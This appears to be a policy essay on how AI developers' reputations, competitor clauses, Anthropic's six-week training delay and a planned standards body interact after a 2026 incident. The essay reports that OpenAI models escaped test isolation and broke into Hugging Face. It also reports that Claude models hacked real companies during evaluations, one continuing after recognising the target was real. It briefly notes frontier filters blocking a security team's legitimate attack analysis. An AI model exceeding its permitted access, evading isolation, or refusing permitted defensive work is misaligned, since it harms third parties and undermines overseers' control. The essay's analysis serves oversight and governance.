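Rivals and researchers first asked for information. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist at the rival start-up Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript of the agents' actions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the incident. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the president of Replit, which makes AI coding tools, said understanding the break-in was vital to the success of the whole industry. By the end of July, Fortune (2026) described almost everyone in AI as pressing OpenAI to disclose more.

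These demands were reasonable even for companies that cared only about themselves. A rival could reassure its customers if OpenAI's models had escaped because of a mistake only OpenAI had made, but if the cause was a training method they all used, the rival needed to know before its own models did the same. OpenAI later published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI had promised further findings from the start, so it's unclear how much the pressure influenced these publications. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some questions remained unanswered even then.

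Hugging Face was conciliatory. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. He also argued that AI safety would be solved through open collaboration, not by any single company working in secret. Hugging Face's business depends on openly available models, so he too drew a lesson that suited his company.

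Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during similar tests. Anthropic had examined 141,006 test runs and found such access in six, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

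Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its account and urged other developers to check their own tests. It then explained that its own case was different because OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation, while the Claude models had used an internet connection that Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had left open by mistake. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, so Anthropic thought the models had plausibly mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values.

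The distinction is real but somewhat generous to Anthropic, which also described its review as proactive although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it. One of Anthropic's models recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but that did not lead it to stop. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out that Anthropic's account of what the models believed relies heavily on their written reasoning, which the company's earlier research found to be an unreliable guide to how models reach decisions.

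Meta also had an incident, which Irregular attributed to the same problem with its test environment, according to ComplexDiscovery. Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A fault at one testing company could therefore affect several AI developers, just as a fault at one supplier could affect several Chinese dairies.

The discoveries at Anthropic and Meta also make spillover harder to measure, because both companies had problems of their own. If their customers or regulators trusted them less in August than in June, those problems justified part of the decline.

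### Enforcing a standard or shifting the blame

Criticising a rival can enforce a norm by embarrassing the rival into changing careless conduct. It can also shift blame by persuading customers and officials that the problem is confined to one company, and perhaps win some of that company's business. The same criticism can do both, so readers can conclude little from a critic's assurance that he isn't thinking about competition.

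In the five-developer example, a firm gains more by shifting blame to a rival than by persuading that rival to buy the precaution. When outsiders blame every developer equally, the rival's precaution saves the firm 6 a year. If the rival has a 5% yearly chance of a scandal, persuading outsiders to blame only the rival each time would be worth an average of 30 a year to the firm.

Shifting blame can still make a rival more careful, but only if the loss moves to the culprit instead of disappearing. The culprit's loss must rise from 600 to 1,000 before the precaution pays for itself, so the culprit would have to bear a sixth of the 2,400 that the other four firms lose. This could happen if customers left it for a competitor. A critic with selfish motives may do some good, provided the accusation is accurate. A critic that falsely claims the problem exists only at a rival protects itself while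 leaving the same fault in its own models.

Critics who want to enforce a norm would name something the rival can change, apply the same test to their own company, and drop the complaint once the rival complies. They would also criticise even companies whose customers they have no hope of winning. Critics who want to shift blame would attack the rival's products in general, keep quiet about similar faults at their own company, and speak up most when the two companies are competing for a contract. Sales material would be especially good evidence of a commercial motive, for example if a company's staff deplored a rival's safety record in public while its salespeople sent the posts to that rival's customers.

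By these tests, the criticism of xAI looks mostly like enforcement. Marks and Barak named a specific omission, and Marks admitted faults in his own company's practice. But both worked for direct competitors, and neither risked much by attacking a company already in disgrace. Better evidence would be whether they criticised their own employers as sharply for comparable lapses, or continued to criticise xAI after it published its report.

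Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face break-in combined openness with self-interest. It volunteered three intrusions that nobody outside had detected and opened talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts, which a company interested only in shifting blame would not have done. However, its list of differences would help it keep customers and placate regulators. More cynically, a company can impress buyers by revealing how capable its models are. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked in its headline whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing".

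Researchers could go beyond individual cases by collecting several years of public statements by developers' staff about rivals. For each statement, they would record whether the critic's own company met the standard at the time and how much the two companies' customers overlapped. The criticism would look like enforcement if it followed safety lapses regardless of who the competitors were, and like marketing if it followed overlapping customers and product launches.

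Neither kind of criticism obliges a developer to do anything. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the break-in also gave new urgency to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

### Customers, investors and the polls

There is too little evidence to say whether OpenAI's customers moved to its rivals or trusted all developers less. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products, so most of them had no immediate reason to leave. In early August, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it strengthened security. Rivals could have gained business from the delay even if buyers trusted them no more than they trusted OpenAI, so sales figures for that period would be hard to interpret.

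Hugging Face's experience shows how a scandal could send customers to a different kind of supplier. When its security team tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained attack commands. The team instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Developers uninvolved in the break-in lost this small piece of business because of their filters, not because Hugging Face distrusted them.

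Surveys from the autumn show widespread unease about AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view in October. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reported that most voters didn't trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. These are opinions about the companies as a group, which is what a shared reputation would produce. But nobody can attribute them to the break-in without comparable surveys from just before July.

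One pair of polls, however, shows opinion of AI improving. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If the break-in damaged opinion of AI in general, the damage had not kept growing. The polls asked about AI and not about any company, so they can't show whether OpenAI fared worse than its competitors.

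Evidence about investors is even weaker. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July 2026. Google and Meta did, but AI was only part of their business, and Meta had also had an incident of its own. Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions in its share prospectus, which shows what it thought investors should know about its conduct, but not whether they valued the company less because of OpenAI's conduct.

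### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

Officials at first focused on the companies with known intrusions. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI alone that it might have broken the law and should preserve its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had already disclosed its three intrusions. The attorneys general may have accepted that Anthropic's case was less serious, or they may simply have been responding to the more famous case.

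Members of Congress treated OpenAI and Anthropic more alike. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, wrote to both companies asking about their security, and Representative Greg Casar wanted both chief executives to testify. Anthropic, which had just explained how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, responded that the whole industry needed to improve. It now had reason to stress what the companies had in common, because Congress was asking about its conduct too.

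The federal government then widened its attention to the industry. AI companies' leaders signed the voluntary White House accord in late September. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, revealed that the agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks (Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

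The inquiry may have had other causes besides the break-in. President Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and an FTC official said the United States had to win the race to superintelligence. Austin suspects that the administration wants to be able to threaten companies with enforcement if they coordinate a slowdown. If so, the FTC would be treating the developers as a group because it feared they would coordinate, not because it couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones.

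Voters seem to want rules for the whole industry. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. A lawmaker who responded to those voters would have little reason to exempt a developer that had never had an intrusion.

In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok. Relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, they asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. Such an order would stop both careful and careless developers. The nonprofits cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, so developers that speak candidly about the danger may be supplying evidence against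 the whole group.

Among lawmakers and other officials, spillover therefore seems to have been stronger than the competition effect after the Hugging Face break-in, while xAI bore most of the penalties after the Grok scandals. One likely reason is that the sexualised images seemed to result from one company's decisions about what its product should allow, while the break-in seemed to come from abilities that every frontier developer was trying to build. Anthropic's findings also made it harder to treat OpenAI as an exception.

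No official appears to have rewarded a rival for OpenAI's failure, as California arguably did when it let Waymo expand after suspending Cruise's permits. Frontier developers had no comparable permits to lose, so officials who wanted to prevent another break-in had fewer ways to act against a single company.

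## Acting alone: competitor clauses and Anthropic's training delay

A frontier developer that holds a model back to make it safer bears the burden of the delay alone, while its rivals share any benefit to the industry's safety and reputation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all addressed this problem in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Each company has left itself room to do less if others do less. But in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed a major training run without waiting for its rivals to agree.

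### What the safety frameworks allow

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has moved ahead without them. The most detailed one is in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases, without comparable safeguards, a model with one of the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Before lowering its own requirements, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

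OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability. A model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI responded by slowing down rather than citing a less careful rival.

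Google DeepMind's provision is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some safeguards do much less for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, so its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise there to announce a change or to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's.

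Anthropic started with a stricter promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more capable models if it didn't yet have the safeguards they would need. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

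In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. TIME reported that the company would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, but would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and no company could meet the highest security standards without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to promise to stop on its own if competitors were "blazing ahead".

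### Would others do it anyway?

Competitor clauses rest on the argument that if a less careful company will soon build the same model anyway, a careful company that stops gives up its influence over the technology without preventing anything.

This argument is most convincing when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model without safeguards. Once a rival has released one, a second adds little danger, and strict safeguards at OpenAI would mostly inconvenience its customers. The argument is much weaker when a model does harm on its own initiative, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. A rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's models any less likely to escape. If each careless developer had an independent 5% yearly chance of losing control of a model, adding a second would raise the industry's yearly risk from 5% to almost 10%.

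OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could address this difference, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful. If five developers each relaxed their safeguards and added one percentage point to the risk, each might call its own increase negligible, although together they would have added five points. Each relaxation would also make the next look smaller by comparison.

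A company invoking the clause would need to know what safeguards its rival has. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't inspect its members, and developers choose much of what they publish, so the company might have to rely on its own suspicions. It would also have a motive to judge the rival harshly. The duty to announce the change is therefore probably the most valuable of OpenAI's conditions, because it would let the rival respond and outsiders compare the two companies' safeguards.

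A competitor clause might even keep rivals careful, because a company that cuts corners to get ahead gains less if it expects the others to follow. But the existing clauses let a company lower its standards when a rival's are low, and don't commit it to raise them when the others do. A company would give up little by promising to pause once every other frontier developer had also agreed to pause, and such a promise would give each company a reason to sign.

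In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley uses rough odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If Anthropic believes the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if it develops advanced AI quickly but only 60% if anyone else does, stopping would be a bad bet. But a rival can reason the same way. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and each believes the chance is 80% if it wins and 60% if the other does. Each then expects a 70% chance of a good outcome if it continues and 60% if it stops, so both continue. At least one of them is wrong about being the more careful, and if both are, the real chance is 60% whoever wins.

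The calculation also assumes that staying in the race doesn't change how the rival behaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too. In the example, continuing improves the odds by ten points at most. If the pressure on the rival lowered the odds by more than that, Anthropic would do better to stop, even if it were the more careful company.

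### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the AI companies described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,386 signatories by the autumn. It says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down immediately. One comment published with the statement warned that the plan would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make matters worse.

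OpenAI was the first to slow down. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that it moved resources towards safety. But OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which was largely its own problem, so the pause is weak evidence that a developer will hold back for the good of the industry.

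The pause does not seem to have driven customers away. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra and was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A longer pause could have hurt OpenAI much more, but a developer can evidently slow down for a few weeks without losing its place in the market.

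That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, since similar but milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. His plan had three steps, each requiring wider cooperation. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did. Common standards and limits on the pace of progress would require agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third step would require agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage.

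Axios reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk backed the call. According to Siddiqui, Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting. He endorsed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Later in September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

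A company that endorses a joint slowdown gives up almost nothing until the others agree to one. A company that would never slow down alone can endorse it sincerely, because it would keep its competitive position if everyone slowed down. A company that expects no agreement can also endorse it to look responsible. A developer's actions before any agreement are therefore better evidence of what it is willing to give up.

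### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, before the developer trains it to be useful and safe. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as their developer intends. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

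Anthropic still offers its current models and continues its smaller-scale research during the delay. But it has moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

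The 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's current wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. He calls the 14-day wait a small first step, so the company may go further. For now, the difference between the two waits is an unusually direct measure of how much less a developer will do alone than when its rivals must do the same.

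### How much time it buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and considers it slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small mainly because researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models further in the meantime, so the new run will start late but with better techniques.

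The shorter wait could matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Developers would continue their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

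| Measure | Who would follow it | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic, as an experiment | 2 to 5 weeks, depending on the milestone |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | All frontier developers, by law | 2 to 5 months, depending on the milestone |

All these figures depend on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has observed yet, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also leave out the value of the safety work. If Anthropic used six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

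Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because Anthropic's next commercial model could reach customers six weeks late while the field as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The company would then take a real loss for a small public benefit, as the free-riding models predict for a firm that takes care alone.

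How much one company's restraint can help also depends on how close its rivals are. If Anthropic were two weeks ahead of everyone else and its progress actually slipped by six weeks, the world would gain only two weeks, because a rival would be ahead for the other four. The same limit applies to a slowdown by American companies, whose models Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than that lead, and so would require an agreement with China.

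Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible. They disagree partly about whether China would respond to restraint by negotiating or by trying to overtake the United States, and a six-week delay to one company's training run is too small to test that.

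### Whether the delay is real

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the delay could be safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computing power on later stages of their training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out from the announcement alone, because they don't know what Anthropic had planned for November. The transfer of more than 100 employees would be harder to explain as a normal lull, particularly if they stay in their new jobs after January.

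Outside evaluators could help settle the matter by checking when the company had scheduled the run, how many people changed jobs, and what computing power it used in the meantime. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators inside the company, and Amodei proposed them in September partly to make promises about pacing verifiable. Anthropic is now a listed company, so investors could also sue over a materially false statement. Another commenter expects that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause.

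Other critics accept that the restraint is real but consider it trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 would be closer. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

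### Whether rivals matched it

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards but not a delay to match Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that it had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do.

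Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had announced no comparable delay by 5 December. Five days is little time to change training plans, and a company could slow down without saying so. But Hassabis and Musk had more than two months after the September call to announce restraint of their own.

RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI also had to slow down by about the same amount that autumn because of its safety problems, so Anthropic may have risked less by waiting. He also thinks both companies may worry less about Chinese competitors because both have made their models harder to copy. On this reading, the delay fits Anthropic's February policy fairly well, since the company became more willing to hold back when it was in a strong position and its closest rival had already slowed down.

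### Who gains

Anthropic's own reputation probably benefits. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and says something similar happens with customers and the media.

This could solve the free-riding problem in the five-developer example, where the precaution costs a firm 10 and saves it 6. If taking the precaution also brought a firm extra recruits and customers worth 5, however many of its rivals did the same, it would gain 11 at a cost of 10. Every firm would then do better by taking the precaution.

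But the reward depends on what recruits and customers can see, which may not be what makes a model safe. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would give other companies a false idea of its appeal. And rivals can copy a research method more easily than a six-week delay. A Fudan University analysis written before the delay argues that Anthropic's safety narrative strengthens its market position, citing, for example, the limits Anthropic set on military use.

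Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so they must already have recovered by at least 10% before the announcement. A further 8% is therefore not unusual for this share, and investors were also reacting to Amodei's proposals for legislation. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be very expensive.

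One developer's delay could help or harm the whole industry's reputation. A developer that visibly puts safety first may reassure people about AI companies in general. However, people who see headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also learn that a leading developer did not consider itself ready to train its next model. They may reasonably conclude that companies that haven't delayed are less careful, or that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought. No survey has yet measured either reaction.

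Rivals could gain market share by using the six weeks to release a better model first. They may also be able to copy any safety methods Anthropic develops and publishes in that time. Anthropic would be at less of a disadvantage if its rivals delayed their runs too, but Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

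## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the pledges of 2026

Anthropic's training delay did not oblige its rivals to do anything, and the Frontier Model Forum cannot impose obligations on them. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body that might be able to. They first wanted the federal government to supervise it, but by September they were preparing to go ahead without federal supervision. The body would then have much weaker powers than its model, FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers.

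### From a federal watchdog to a private one

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published the original proposal on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. AI companies would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford expert staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. It would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model.

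At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for skills such as hacking and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) mentions this power in its opening sentence.

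The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had similar ideas. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans that the three men published within five weeks of one another. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single American-led body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than self-regulation and asked for a federal agency that could block a release.

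Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan says the draft had too little support inside the administration, which could also be true.

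李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The three were already talking before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI was still publicly proposing shared safety standards on 30 November, which suggests the companies had not yet settled them.

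### What the Authority would do

The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises.

The incident reports may be the most useful of these. A review before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally when they escaped. A quick report might have led other developers to check their own test environments. But a company can report only what it knows, and Anthropic took months to notice its models' earliest intrusions. The rules would therefore need to specify how often developers should search for incidents as well as what to report.

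The working group has not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. According to 李, some members of the group doubt that the centre has the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests, but the two bodies' roles could overlap.

Whoever does the testing will need access to unreleased models. Developers now grant outsiders access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that an independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let it see. Guaranteed access would make the body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A private body would have to defend every leading developer's secrets without a government agency's protection.

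The Authority would define which abilities bring a model within its scope, but the group hasn't worked out who may join. It does not expect to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chairman and scientific adviser, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached all the candidates. Christiano has also advised the government's testing centre, so he knows the work well, but his seat on the foundation's board would make it harder for the Authority to show that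 it was independent of OpenAI.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one to respond to public concern. The Authority is supposed to be better at enforcement than the Forum, but the companies have not yet said what it would do to a member that broke its rules.

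### How FINRA makes brokers obey

FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. It can inspect a member's books, demand testimony, and fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm can no longer do business with the public.

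FINRA's fines depend on this threat. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, but brokers still pay them if they want to keep working as brokers.

A 1938 law let brokers form an association under the SEC's supervision and allowed its members to deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, a broker could stay out, but had to trade with members on the same terms as the general public. The AI companies could not safely copy even that voluntary arrangement without a similar law, because competitors that agree to treat outsiders worse may be breaking antitrust law.

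The SEC's supervision also protects small firms from rivals that might use FINRA against them. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Industry funding still creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry, though those representatives can also acquire conflicts of interest. The article recommends that no money from AI companies go towards deciding what counts as safe. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment instead.

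| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as planned | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Almost all brokerage firms, by law | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Undecided | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Federal supervision | SEC | Yes | None | None |
| Who does the checking | FINRA's examiners | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Undecided | Company staff and an outside auditor |
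| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for models that fail | Not specified | None announced |

A private body could write penalties into its membership contract, such as the loss of a large deposit for breaking the rules. But a developer could refuse to join, or leave when the rules became inconvenient, and keep selling its models. The Authority could not block a release or demand documents from a company that had never agreed to provide them.

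### The pledge at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety pledge. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the pledge the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump had adopted for AI.

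The pledge asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
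3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Three of these four layers are inside the company. The other, the outside auditor, could add the most, but none of the layers sets a common limit on how dangerous a model may be. Responsible Care's certification had a similar gap and no clear effect on pollution. An AI company could meet the third requirement by choosing an undemanding auditor, though the Authority's plan to certify auditors might prevent this.

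The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and good practice. The Authority could do this work for them, but only if Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted a body that three other companies had designed.

Trump called the pledge "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball noticed that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) out of his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Yet the FTC may be best placed to hold companies to the pledge, because a firm that publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers.

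Private lawsuits may also put more pressure on the companies than the pledge does. OpenAI already faces a class action alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated a California law against unauthorised access to computers. If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI will have to pay damages for what its models did, whereas there is no fixed penalty for breaking the pledge. Future plaintiffs could also cite the four layers as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care.

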